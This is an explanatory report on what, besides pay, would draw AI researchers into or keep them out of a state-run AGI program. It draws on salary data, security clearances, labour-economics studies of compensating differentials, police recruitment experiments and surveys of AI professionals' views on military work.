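# Why AI researchers would or would not join a state AGI program: reasons other than pay

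## What would a state AGI program ask researchers to give up?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The organizations closest to building it are frontier labs, the private companies that train the most capable AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose staff have much of the world's experience in training such models. A state AGI program would be a project to build AGI that a government directs and staffs, either in its own laboratory or in companies it has taken over.

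Governments have seldom faced this kind of competition when recruiting scientists for huge projects. An AI researcher in 2026 very likely has a stock grant available elsewhere, which a physicist who turned down Los Alamos in 1943 did not. Pay is therefore the first obstacle, but it may not be the deciding one. Researchers also care what their work is for, who commands them, whom they may talk to about it and where they can go afterward, and a state program would change all of these.

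### Three forms it could take

How much researchers would have to give up depends on how the government set up the program. A new government laboratory would be the smallest change for someone used to a university or a company. The obvious template is the US Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories, which do both open science and weapons work. Contractors manage all but one of them, so most of their scientists are not civil servants and are not on the civil-service pay scale. Chessen and Martell (2025) argued for a roughly similar program in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. They would model the program on Apollo, which they describe as public and civilian-led, and have it pay for safety research and for technical approaches that companies neglect.

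Most people picture a military-run project because of the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell put the annual cost of the two programs at about the same share of the economy, 0.4 percent, which would be $100 billion today. But the bomb project was classified, led by the military, and had one purpose. Chessen and Martell object to this model because of public trust and an arms race with China, and they barely discuss hiring. The features they dislike would also affect researchers' working conditions, because a classified project can't let its staff publish freely, and in a military one officers decide what the work is for.

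The third possibility leaves the frontier labs standing and puts them under state direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected something like this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from 2024. He thought it unlikely, though possible, that lab researchers would end up as employees of the military. He expected an arrangement closer to the one the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, with the labs merging more or less voluntarily. The state could also get there by degrees: a contract here, a seat on the board there, then a veto over large training runs. (The Pentagon and Anthropic have already fallen out over what the military may do with the company's models.)

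A researcher in a lab that went this way might never receive a job offer. The terms of the existing job would change, and the researcher would have to decide whether to stay. The government would probably find it easier to keep researchers this way than to persuade them to move to a desert laboratory, since people who do nothing remain on the staff.

### Where the idea stands

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The recommendation gave the idea official standing and a lasting name, though some people object to the comparison. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

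Aschenbrenner forecast that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location by some point between late 2026 and 2028. He presented this more as a prediction than a wish, mainly because he argued that no private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its models. Protecting them would take "extreme vetting", constant monitoring of the core team, work inside a SCIF (a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room or building secured for classified work) and "reduced freedom to leave". On this argument, these restrictions are the reason to involve the state, so a program that dropped them to attract staff would lose much of its purpose.

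So far there is no public sign of researchers moving to a secure site, though two years of the forecast's window remain. Washington is paying attention, however. At the end of September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Days later President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) listed the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. The choice of leader fits Aschenbrenner's picture of the security state waking up.

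*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. These measures fit a state program less well, because auditors and regulators make sense only if companies go on building the models.

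Some writers in 2026 also called for outright nationalization. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Their research would continue in something like national labs, and their data centers would run like water or power utilities. This would not strictly be a state AGI program, because Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal and want the public labs to drop it. By contrast, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and too dangerous to leave with oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes nationalization in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he treats such calls as a reflexive response to every major technological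 revolution.

As of early December 2026, the United States has no publicly known state AGI program. A secret one is conceivable, but the departure of several hundred well-known researchers would be hard to hide. Schneier and Sanders cite public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as examples of AI as a public service. China is harder to judge because its best-known models come from companies, and outsiders cannot easily see how far the state directs those companies.

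### The Genesis Mission

The existing American effort closest to a state AGI program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it under Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, and aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) describes the centerpiece as a platform that uses federal scientific data to train foundation models for science (large models adaptable to many tasks) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

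The order came with no money. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million in awards, largely to national labs and partly for projects it had planned before Genesis existed. Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million for a consortium on self-improving models across several scientific fields, which is about as close as Genesis comes to frontier AI research. By July 2026 the program was much larger and several agencies were contributing, according to Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 297 projects in the first year's cohort.

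The Department of Energy now writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the 2025 order said AI, which can mislead, because the work is still physics, chemistry, energy and national security research, spread across national labs, universities and companies. Nobody is assembling a team to build a general system. Genesis is also weak evidence on recruitment, since most of the money goes to people who already work in those places. The department calls the SI race a race for scientific talent, and in response it plans to help prepare 100,000 science and technology professionals over ten years. That plan trains newcomers and does little to recruit the few hundred people Aschenbrenner had in mind.

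The department hasn't looked like a stable employer either. At a House hearing in December 2025, Representative Deborah Ross welcomed Genesis but complained that the administration had "fired world-class scientists" and proposed a 7 percent cut to the department's Office of Science. Almost a year later, Gil was still rebutting reports that research funds were being diverted to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

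### The size of the pay gap

Anthropic's plan to list its shares has made unusually good pay data public. The data are in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on November 2. Based on that filing, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports an average compensation cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year.

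The average covers all of Anthropic's staff, about 5,300 people according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so it includes recruiters and lawyers as well as researchers, and a few very large pay packages raise it. It also measures what staff cost the company, including benefits and payroll taxes, which is more than they take home. Leading researchers presumably still earn well above the average.

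Most of the money is stock, which made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. The rest comes to roughly $450,000 per employee per year. The stock could end up worth far more than its accounting cost, or less. In June, with Anthropic valued at $965 billion, Nolan (2026) wrote that a listing could make hundreds of employees millionaires. Companies usually hand over such shares in installments over several years, so anyone who leaves for a government job partway through forfeits the rest.

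Federal law caps salaries on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, at just under $200,000 a year. Anthropic's average cost per employee is more than six times that, and more than double even without stock. The cap excludes federal pensions and health insurance, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the government, but no pension would close a gap that large. Anthropic's staff cost $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, close to the Genesis Mission's entire $5 billion.

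The pay gap would depend on the kind of program. Special hiring authorities let agencies exceed the pay cap for a small number of posts, and a contractor-run laboratory could pay more than the civil service, though it would have no shares to give. If the state directed the existing labs, salaries might hardly change, and the main uncertainty would be what happened to employees' equity. Schneier and Sanders make the strictest proposal, which is to align pay with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees go elsewhere. Those employees could leave for better pay only if other labs still offered it.

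Very high pay does not always keep people either. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, despite having been recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. One departure proves little, and the reason is not public, but it suggests that researchers don't simply go to the highest bidder.

### Clearances and compartments

Almost any serious version of the program would involve classified work, so researchers would need a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. In the United States, an agency or contractor has to sponsor the applicant, who then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign friends and travel, debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials judge the findings against a common set of guidelines,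 and some agencies also require a polygraph. Higher-level clearances can take many months, and a frontier lab could hire the same person and put them to work in that time. After approval, cleared people have to report foreign travel and close foreign contacts, and automated checks of their records continue. Ordinarily only US citizens qualify, and many people at frontier labs are not citizens.

Compartmentalization restricts each cleared person to the secrets their task requires, and for the most sensitive programs an official admits people one at a time to a named compartment. In daily work this means leaving the phone outside the secure facility (SCIF), using computers with no connection to the open internet, and not asking the team next door why its training run failed. Compartmentalization would hurt AI research particularly, because so much of the work is reading other people's code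 and logs and borrowing their techniques. A safety researcher might have to judge a model without seeing the data it was trained on. The change from lab life would be abrupt, at least by Aschenbrenner's account of the labs in 2024, which had employees with "zero vetting" and hardly any internal controls.

### The other terms of the job

In economics, a compensating differential is the pay a worker gives up for an attractive feature of a job, or the extra pay they demand for an unattractive one. A feature other than pay is a draw if it makes a researcher more willing to take the job and a deterrent if it makes them less willing. How much these features matter depends on the researcher's outside option, the best job they could have instead, which is usually at a frontier lab.

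| Feature of the job | Direction | How it would act on a researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and patriotism | Draw | People who want to serve their country or the public accept lower pay to do it. |
| Fear of a rival | Draw | Someone who expects a hostile state to reach AGI first comes to see staying out as a danger in itself. |
| Concern about AI risk | Either | A worried researcher joins to make the program more careful, or refuses so as not to speed it up. |
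| Access to compute | Draw | The program offers experiments that the researcher could not run anywhere else. |
| Secrecy and publication bans | Deterrent | Good work no longer earns a reputation among peers outside. |
| Military command and uses | Deterrent | People who object to weapons work decline, or quit when the orders change. |
| Loyalty investigations and political interference | Deterrent | Researchers with foreign ties or outspoken politics expect rejection now or dismissal later. |
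| Limits on later jobs | Deterrent | Anyone who might want to return to a private lab hesitates to enter at all. |

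## How much pay will scientists trade for other things?

Low pay would be less of an obstacle for a state AGI program if researchers would give up a lot of money for the other things it offered. Economists have long tried to put prices on such things. Adam Smith observed that wages vary with "the ease or hardship, the cleanliness or dirtiness" of the work and with how honorable it is. Honor in this sense is fairly close to what recruiters now call mission.

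An employer offering the less pleasant of two otherwise similar jobs has to pay more, because nobody would take that job at equal pay. The difference in pay is called a compensating differential. An employer whose jobs are attractive in other ways can pay less, and a government that can't match lab salaries would be relying on that.

People do trade pay for other things. Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, a review of the field, cites a finding from American payroll data that 40 percent of moves between employers are to a lower-paying firm. Some of those workers were presumably leaving failing companies, but that is unlikely to explain so many moves. It is hard to work out how much money they gave up, and for what.

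### Why the trade is hard to see

People in pleasant jobs usually earn more than people in unpleasant ones, so comparing pay across workers is a poor way to measure how much they would give up for better conditions. Bell explains in *Pricing Job Amenities* that able people can get better pay and better conditions at the same time. If a strong candidate gets a high salary, an interesting project and flexible hours, while a weak candidate gets none of them, comparing the two makes it seem that employers must pay people extra to accept flexible hours.

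Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais ran an experiment in which an employer gave real job candidates a choice between packages of pay and conditions. On average, the candidates would accept about 8 percent less pay to work from home. Inferring this trade-off from ordinary wage statistics would give the wrong sign, because Mas and Pallais also found that Americans with a formal arrangement to work from home earned about 10 percent more than other workers, even after allowing for education, age and many other factors.

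Differences in ability are only one source of bias in estimates of how much pay workers trade for other things. Mas argues that firms offering home working also tend to be more productive and to share some of the gains with staff, which raises pay regardless of workers' ability. Job features also come in bundles, so an employer that improves one condition may worsen another. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, reports that following the same workers over time reduced the bias from ability but exposed other biases.

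### Scientists with several offers

Scott Stern addressed the ability problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by surveying biologists on the job market, some of whom held several offers at once. They were finishing a first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical center and looking for a long-term job. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 people, according to *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes that covers the paper in detail. For each offer, Stern recorded the starting salary and three signs of a scientific orientation: whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the newcomer could continue existing research.

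Comparing offers made to the same person holds ability constant. Suppose a strong biologist has two offers of $100,000 from firms that allow publishing and one of $120,000 from a firm that doesn't. A weaker biologist has one offer of $60,000 from a firm that allows publishing and two of $72,000 from firms that don't. Each would give up 17 percent of salary to publish. But if we pool the six offers, the publishing jobs average about $87,000 and the others $88,000. The discount almost disappears because the stronger biologist received more of the publishing offers.

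Stern's real data showed a similar pattern. When he pooled the offers, science-oriented jobs seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference was too small to be meaningful. When he compared offers made to the same person, science-oriented jobs paid less. After he controlled for job type, their salaries were about 17 percent lower (a gap of 0.19 log points, which Williams rounds to 20 percent). The result was similar when he left out academic jobs, where pay is low for many reasons. Jobs with strong colleagues and freedom to choose projects also paid less.

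This is a net figure, and the scientists' own taste for publishing may be stronger than it suggests. Stern allowed for the possibility that open science makes researchers more productive, and that they capture some of the gain in their pay. In his model, the difference in salary between a science-oriented job and another job is

γ(φβ − α)

where γ is the scientist's ability, β is the gain in productivity, φ is the share of that gain the scientist can bargain for, and α is the value the scientist puts on doing science in the open. A discount appears only if α is larger than φβ, so any productivity gain hides part of the taste.

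The figure could also reflect ambition, since published papers advertise a scientist to future employers and a biologist might accept less now to earn more later. Stern's data can't separate this motive from love of science. The distinction matters less for a program that forbids publishing, because its researchers lose what they value about publishing in either case. The bigger problem is that 66 biologists are weak evidence for a general law, and the jobs surely differed in ways a survey could not capture.

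Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein later built a model on Stern's result, which Williams also taught. Their scientists care about choosing what to work on. A university leaves them the choice and pays R, the least they would accept. A firm can order them onto its own project and so has to pay

R + (1 − p)z

where p is the chance that a scientist would have picked the firm's project anyway, and z is how much the scientist dislikes working on the wrong one. A government laboratory that let people follow their interests could hire at the university's price. A state AGI program with one goal and a chain of command would be in the firm's position, and would owe its staff extra. A shared mission could bring that extra close to zero, because p is near 1 for people who already want to do what the program would order. But it would not bring their pay below R, and for someone at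 a frontier lab R is very high.

### A price that differs from person to person

Stern's figure is an average, which is less useful to a program that wants a few hundred particular people. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) used a survey of more than 1,900 American science and engineering PhD candidates to study how much extra pay each would want for giving up publishing. Some would not give it up at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so for no extra pay.

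*The Price of Silence*, an earlier paper, draws on a survey of 1,400 life scientists, who stated the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in how much publishing they allowed. This gives a price for each person, which Stern's method cannot do. Some respondents saw publishing as a burden. The answers are hypothetical, though, and students who haven't yet seen a job offer may not know what salary they would accept.

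People who valued recognition from peers or wanted to contribute to society wanted more money to stay silent than those who cared most about money. This is a problem for a secret program whose recruiters hope that idealists will accept low pay.

In Sauermann and Roach's 2011 working paper, scientists who rated their own ability highly, and those from top institutions, wanted more extra pay to give up publishing. They also expected higher pay whether or not they could publish, so an employer that allows publishing still has to pay them more than other scientists, and one that restricts it has to pay them even more. An employer could keep its secrets for less money by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but it would probably end up with a weaker staff.

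Startups are a more hopeful comparison, since they too compete with richer employers for the same people. Roach and Sauermann (2022), in *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?*, followed 2,394 science and engineering PhDs from graduate school into their first industry jobs. Those who joined startups earned about 17 percent less than their peers in established firms, and the gap lasted several years. It was widest for the most able, at roughly 20 percent according to ESMT Berlin (2023), Sauermann's business school. Because the survey had asked about career preferences before anyone took a job, Roach and Sauermann could show that many people wanted to work in a startup and that startups hired the most able of them, rather than just taking people established firms had passed over.

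A state program might also be able to hire good researchers for less pay if enough of them liked the idea of it. But startups offer autonomy, variety and very little bureaucracy, which a classified government project probably could not. Some startup recruits also gave up part of their pay to learn how to found a company.

### An illustration with AI salaries

These discounts are all between 8 and 20 percent. The following illustration uses round numbers to compare them with the pay cut an AI researcher would face. Take someone who earns $1.5 million a year, a little above Anthropic's average cost per employee, and would earn $200,000 in government. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. The loss from moving is then

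ln(1,500,000 ÷ 200,000) = ln(7.5) ≈ 2.01 log points

Stern's discount is 0.19 on the same scale. To make up the difference, the program would need ten or eleven attractions, each worth as much as the freedom to publish. The researcher would have to accept 87 percent less pay.

Savings reduce the loss. If the same researcher has investments that yield $800,000 a year, total income falls from $2.3 million to $1 million, and the loss is ln(2.3), or about 0.83. That is still more than four times Stern's figure. The table shows the loss at other levels of wealth, assuming a 4 percent annual yield and ignoring taxes.

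| Savings | Yearly income from savings | Loss from the move (log points) | Multiple of Stern's discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2.01 | 10.6 |
| $10 million | $400,000 | 1.15 | 6.1 |
| $20 million | $800,000 | 0.83 | 4.4 |
| $100 million | $4 million | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| $150 million | $6 million | 0.19 | 1.0 |

So a researcher would need about $150 million before one attraction of ordinary size would make up for the pay cut. This assumes that rich people would give up the same share of their total income for it as a young biologist would, and so far more dollars. It is at least plausible that they would give up more, since better-paid workers generally have better working conditions.

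Losing the ability to publish would normally count against the program. A researcher who can publish now but could not in a classified project loses another 0.19, for a total of 2.20, while one whose lab already keeps everything secret loses nothing extra. Stern's number is useful here because it shows how much one valued feature of a job is worth, but the program would have to offer valued features other than publishing.

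Researchers might give up much more pay for a mission they believe in than for the freedom to publish. Someone who believes the program will determine whether humanity survives might work for almost nothing, and studies of ordinary jobs can't rule that out. But such people would be exceptions to the pattern those studies measured, and a government could not plan its recruitment around them without knowing how many there are.

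### Researchers who are already rich

The blogger jhallard claims that a surprising fraction of core researchers at frontier labs already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which would put them in the lower rows of that table. For them, jhallard argues, another million matters less than mission, prestige and interesting problems. The essay, *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, was prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. It gives no count, though jhallard spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab and so may well know. The claim also covers only core researchers, and jhallard adds that newer recruits have different incentives.

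Much of this wealth is probably in shares of private companies, and researchers can't use it for living expenses until they sell. Anthropic's planned listing would make its shares easier to sell, which might do more to make government salaries bearable than any special pay authority Congress could pass. It wouldn't help people whose shares haven't vested.

Wealth also makes it easier for researchers to turn down a state program, because they can retire, start a company or wait for a better government. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, left to found a startup (Kahn 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*). The pay cut and the threat of losing the job matter less to rich researchers, so every other term of employment matters more.

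Some researchers appear to have turned down very large offers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Altman was not a neutral source, and Meta did later recruit from OpenAI. Those who refused also gave up less than it seems, because they kept valuable shares in a fast-growing company. A government job would offer neither such bonuses nor such shares.

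It is equally hard to tell from departures how much pay scientists will give up. Noam Shazeer, who helped build Google's early chatbot, left in frustration because the company was slow to turn it into a product. Google rehired him in 2024 through a deal in which it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license his startup's technology. In June 2026 he left again, for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Kahn gives no figures for what their new employers offered, so neither move can be counted as a pay cut. Still, if Google was too slow and bureaucratic for Shazeer the first time, a federal program would have trouble keeping someone like him.

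### Would loyalty to a lab carry over to the state?

The best evidence that AI researchers will give up money for a cause comes from the labs' own histories. As jhallard points out, OpenAI began as a nonprofit and attracted leading researchers without offering them much chance of getting rich. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety when leaving looked like a bad financial decision. Leaving turned out to be very profitable, so it is harder to tell whether people who joined later were idealistic or expected it to pay well.

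Even if the idealism is real, a government may not be able to draw on it. Those founders had chosen their purpose and colleagues, and had some say in how the place was run. *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities*, which asked 20,000 Danish job movers what pay it would take to get them back to their previous jobs, suggests that this kind of fit matters a great deal. Moves to jobs paying 10 percent more came with a 5 percent loss in the value of everything else. Only 0.7 points of that loss reflected differences between firms as a whole, and most of it was specific to the person and the job. If AI researchers are similar, a government that took over a lab could not assume that the staff would still accept lower pay.

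The blogger jhallard imagines what would happen if the state forced a lab to remove safety behavior from a model. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems do what people intend), because they have strong convictions and enough money to give up their unvested shares. Later, as political risk drives down the company's value, the people who came for the money leave too. This invented scenario describes coercion, and a program that researchers helped design might go quite differently.

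However, someone who joined a lab because they wanted AGI to go well, and has since seen commercial pressure shape its decisions, might reasonably see a public program as a better place to pursue that goal. In the terms of Aghion and his colleagues, their p would be high. But they would be joining because of the program's purpose and rules, so the government would have to settle those before it knew who was willing to come.

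## Do mission and patriotism bring AI researchers into state work?

Public service motivation is a wish to serve the public that leads some people to prefer government work. People often group it with patriotism, which is attachment to a country, and with attachment to a particular mission, such as making AGI safe. But these motives can lead people to different employers. Someone who mainly wants to serve the public might be happy in a health ministry, while a patriot might prefer a defense contractor. Someone devoted to AI safety will work for whoever seems to be doing the most about it, which could be a government at one time and a charity at another.

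Recruiters for a state AGI program would presumably appeal to all of these motives, and many people feel more than one. But patriotism does little to attract foreigners, and the frontier labs employ many of them. People who join for a mission stay committed only while the program keeps to it, so a government that hired safety researchers and then changed the program's purpose could expect to lose them.

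### Does an appeal to service attract applicants?

Public-spirited people seem to seek out public work. In *Trust the Police?*, Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann had applicants to the German police play a trust game, in which one player gives money to a second, who decides how much to return. The applicants returned larger shares than people who had not applied. They also spent more on rewarding and punishing other players when they could enforce cooperation as a third party.

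Recruiters may not get more applicants by talking about service. *More Than Public Service* (Linos, 2018) tested this with postcards from the police department in Chattanooga, Tennessee. About 22,000 registered voters aged 21 to 39 received either no postcard or one that stressed service, impact, the challenge of the job or its career benefits. Of those who got no postcard, 0.21 percent applied, compared with 0.32 percent for the service message, 0.44 for impact, 0.56 for career benefits and 0.60 for challenge. Only the career and challenge messages were clearly better than sending nothing, and the extra applicants seemed no worse than the others.

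These percentages are based on very few applicants. The Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that works with governments, advises police departments to send no postcard to about half the sample. If Chattanooga did that, each message went to roughly 2,750 people, and the challenge postcard drew about eight more applicants than the service one.

The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) found that the ranking of messages also changed from city to city. In Portland, Oregon, a postcard about salary did best, and one about serving the neighborhood may have put people off. In Tacoma, Washington, a message about belonging did best. In Fort Worth, Texas, the team emailed people who had already expressed interest in joining the police, and no message made a measurable difference. When the team pooled results from three cities, the challenge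 message again did better than the service message, though the service postcard raised the share of applicants who were black.

One explanation from the Behavioral Insights Team is that a police department may already have reached everyone who wants the job purely to serve, so other messages bring in new people. The Tacoma results fit this loosely, since the service postcard worked on people who had never been in the military but had no effect on veterans, who had presumably heard the appeal before.

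AI researchers may be in a similar position to the veterans. Frontier labs already tell their staff that the work matters to all of humanity, so a government would be offering a mission to people who think they already have one. But hardly anyone has asked these researchers to serve the state, so the appeal could still be new to them. In any case, a postcard only gets someone to apply, and applying to the police is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up most of a lab salary.

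Governments can also weaken the appeal by how they advertise jobs. In a survey experiment, Sievert, Vogel and Feeney found that people were less inclined to apply for public-sector jobs when the advertisement was full of formal rules.

### What AI professionals said about Pentagon work

Three surveys published between 2020 and 2022 give a more mixed picture of whether AI professionals would work with the military than Google employees' 2018 protest against a Pentagon contract suggested. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed industry professionals for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences.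 *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, published by the think tank RAND in 2022, covers software engineers more broadly.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Response rate | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 machine-learning researchers | 17% | Trust in institutions, and views on other researchers' military work |
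| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | 160 professionals with AI skills at US companies | 4% | Willingness to work on Pentagon-funded AI projects |
| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | 1,178 software engineers | 1.1% | Comfort with possible military uses of AI |

(A later comparison by CSET dates its own survey to 2019 and gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent. The table follows the original report, according to which only the preparatory focus groups took place in 2019.)

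Of the 140 people who answered the main CSET question, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 39 percent felt neutral and 24 percent felt negative. When asked to give the most convincing reason for such work in their own words, about 65 percent mentioned doing good, most often for the country, and 40 percent mentioned research and funding opportunities. But when people picked the benefits they personally found compelling from a list, interesting problems came first and access to unique resources second, while just under half chose civic duty. Apparently many people think patriotism is a good reason to do the work but would themselves do it for the interesting problems, a result similar to that of the police postcards.

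Civic duty was also the only benefit on the list that people with positive and negative views chose at statistically similar rates. Half of those with positive views chose advancing the Defense Department's mission, but none of the 17 with negative views did. With groups this small, the survey could easily have missed a real difference over civic duty. Still, a researcher could plausibly feel a duty to the public and want no part in the department's mission.

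The most common reason against was concern about doing harm, which 59 percent gave in their own words. On the list of drawbacks, discomfort with how the department would use the work came first, followed by paperwork, clearances, limited resources and restrictions on publishing. Few people worried about low prestige or what their peers would think. Those who already felt positive were more likely than those who felt negative to complain about clearances and limited resources. A government could at least improve resources, which might win over more of the people already inclined to come.

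In an experiment, Aiken and colleagues also described one of five imaginary contracts to each participant and asked whether they would work on it. For a project to predict extreme weather, 86 percent were willing when it was for American disaster relief and 81 percent when the relief was global. Only 42 percent were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective. Each version went to between 19 and 27 people, so the 42 percent represents eight people, but the overall difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was too large to attribute to chance.

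Asked separately what would make them more willing, most respondents chose a global benefit such as humanitarian relief, and most also chose funding for basic research only. Just over 40 percent chose defensive uses, and about as many chose a stronger commitment to safety. These preferences are hard for an AGI program to satisfy, because the same general system could forecast storms and plan attacks, and researchers who helped build it could not limit their contribution to the uses they support.

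### Whom they trusted

More than three-quarters of the CSET respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, and about as many trusted academia. Only a minority trusted the US government or the US military to do so. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The American public gave it 1.56 in 2018. Researchers trusted the government of the country where they worked more than its military, and trusted international scientific bodies more than either. A civilian program would therefore have had an advantage over a military one, at least in 2019.

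Respondents also distinguished between kinds of military work. While 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 6 percent strongly opposed them working on logistics algorithms.

The RAND survey similarly found that most software engineers were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, including disaster relief and supply chains, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. At each of three large software companies, at least a third of respondents were uneasy about lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, the U.S. Department of Defense's request for permission to run the survey, shows that the Pentagon paid for the study.

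### Why the surveys say little about an AGI program

About 96 percent of the people CSET invited did not respond, and in the RAND survey almost 99 percent did not. The CSET respondents matched the wider group in employer size and location, but their opinions may still have been unusual. Aiken and her colleagues also tried an invitation that did not mention national defense, and it did not noticeably change the response rate. This is mildly reassuring, because people with strong feelings about the military would have had less reason to open that version.

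A bigger problem is that all three surveys took place before ChatGPT, when few respondents can have expected a government to consider building AGI within the decade. No public survey since then seems to cover whether AI researchers would join a state AGI program. The nearest recent evidence is about the general public. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from a Washington think tank, found that 14 percent of Americans most trusted the military with decisions about AI, and the same share most trusted AI companies. The most common choice, at 22 percent, was an independent scientific or ethics board. In 2018 the public rated each institution separately, so these figures do not show that trust in the military has fallen.

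The CSET questions were also about projects, mostly at the respondent's existing company. In the experiment, the employer was considering a bid for a Pentagon contract, so anyone who agreed to help would have kept their salary, colleagues and stock. The answers are some evidence about labs that come under state direction but keep their staff. They are much weaker evidence about a government laboratory, because joining one would mean leaving an employer that most respondents trusted for one that most did not.

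Stated willingness is also weak evidence of what people would do. In the CSET experiment, 36 percent said they would express interest in joining the project and 20 percent said they would avoid it. Resigning, or threatening to, was among the least popular responses. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Both results may be accurate, since such weapons are a harder case than the imaginary headset in the CSET experiment, but nobody tracked what the respondents later did. Answers to the RAND question are even weaker evidence of behavior, because an engineer may be comfortable with the army using AI to manage its supplies but not want to write the software.

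A program that needs a few hundred people does not have to appeal to most of the field. If even a small part of that 38 percent would actually take a government job, there would be enough candidates, though they might not know how to train a frontier model. A government that has hired such people provides better evidence of whether they will move.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and was aiming for 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report by its chair (Hogarth, 2024). AISI now has more than 100 technical staff.

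Some of them had held senior jobs at frontier labs. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Chris Summerfield came from Oxford, where he was a professor of cognitive neuroscience. AISI also recruited from nonprofits and from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

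Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to AISI's 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. At the top level, £71,525 of the £145,000 is ordinary civil-service pay and the rest is a special technical allowance. The employer's pension contribution adds about £21,000, but the total is still less than a fifth of Anthropic's average cost per employee. It is unclear how many recruits took a pay cut that large, because £145,000 could well be a raise for someone leaving a university.

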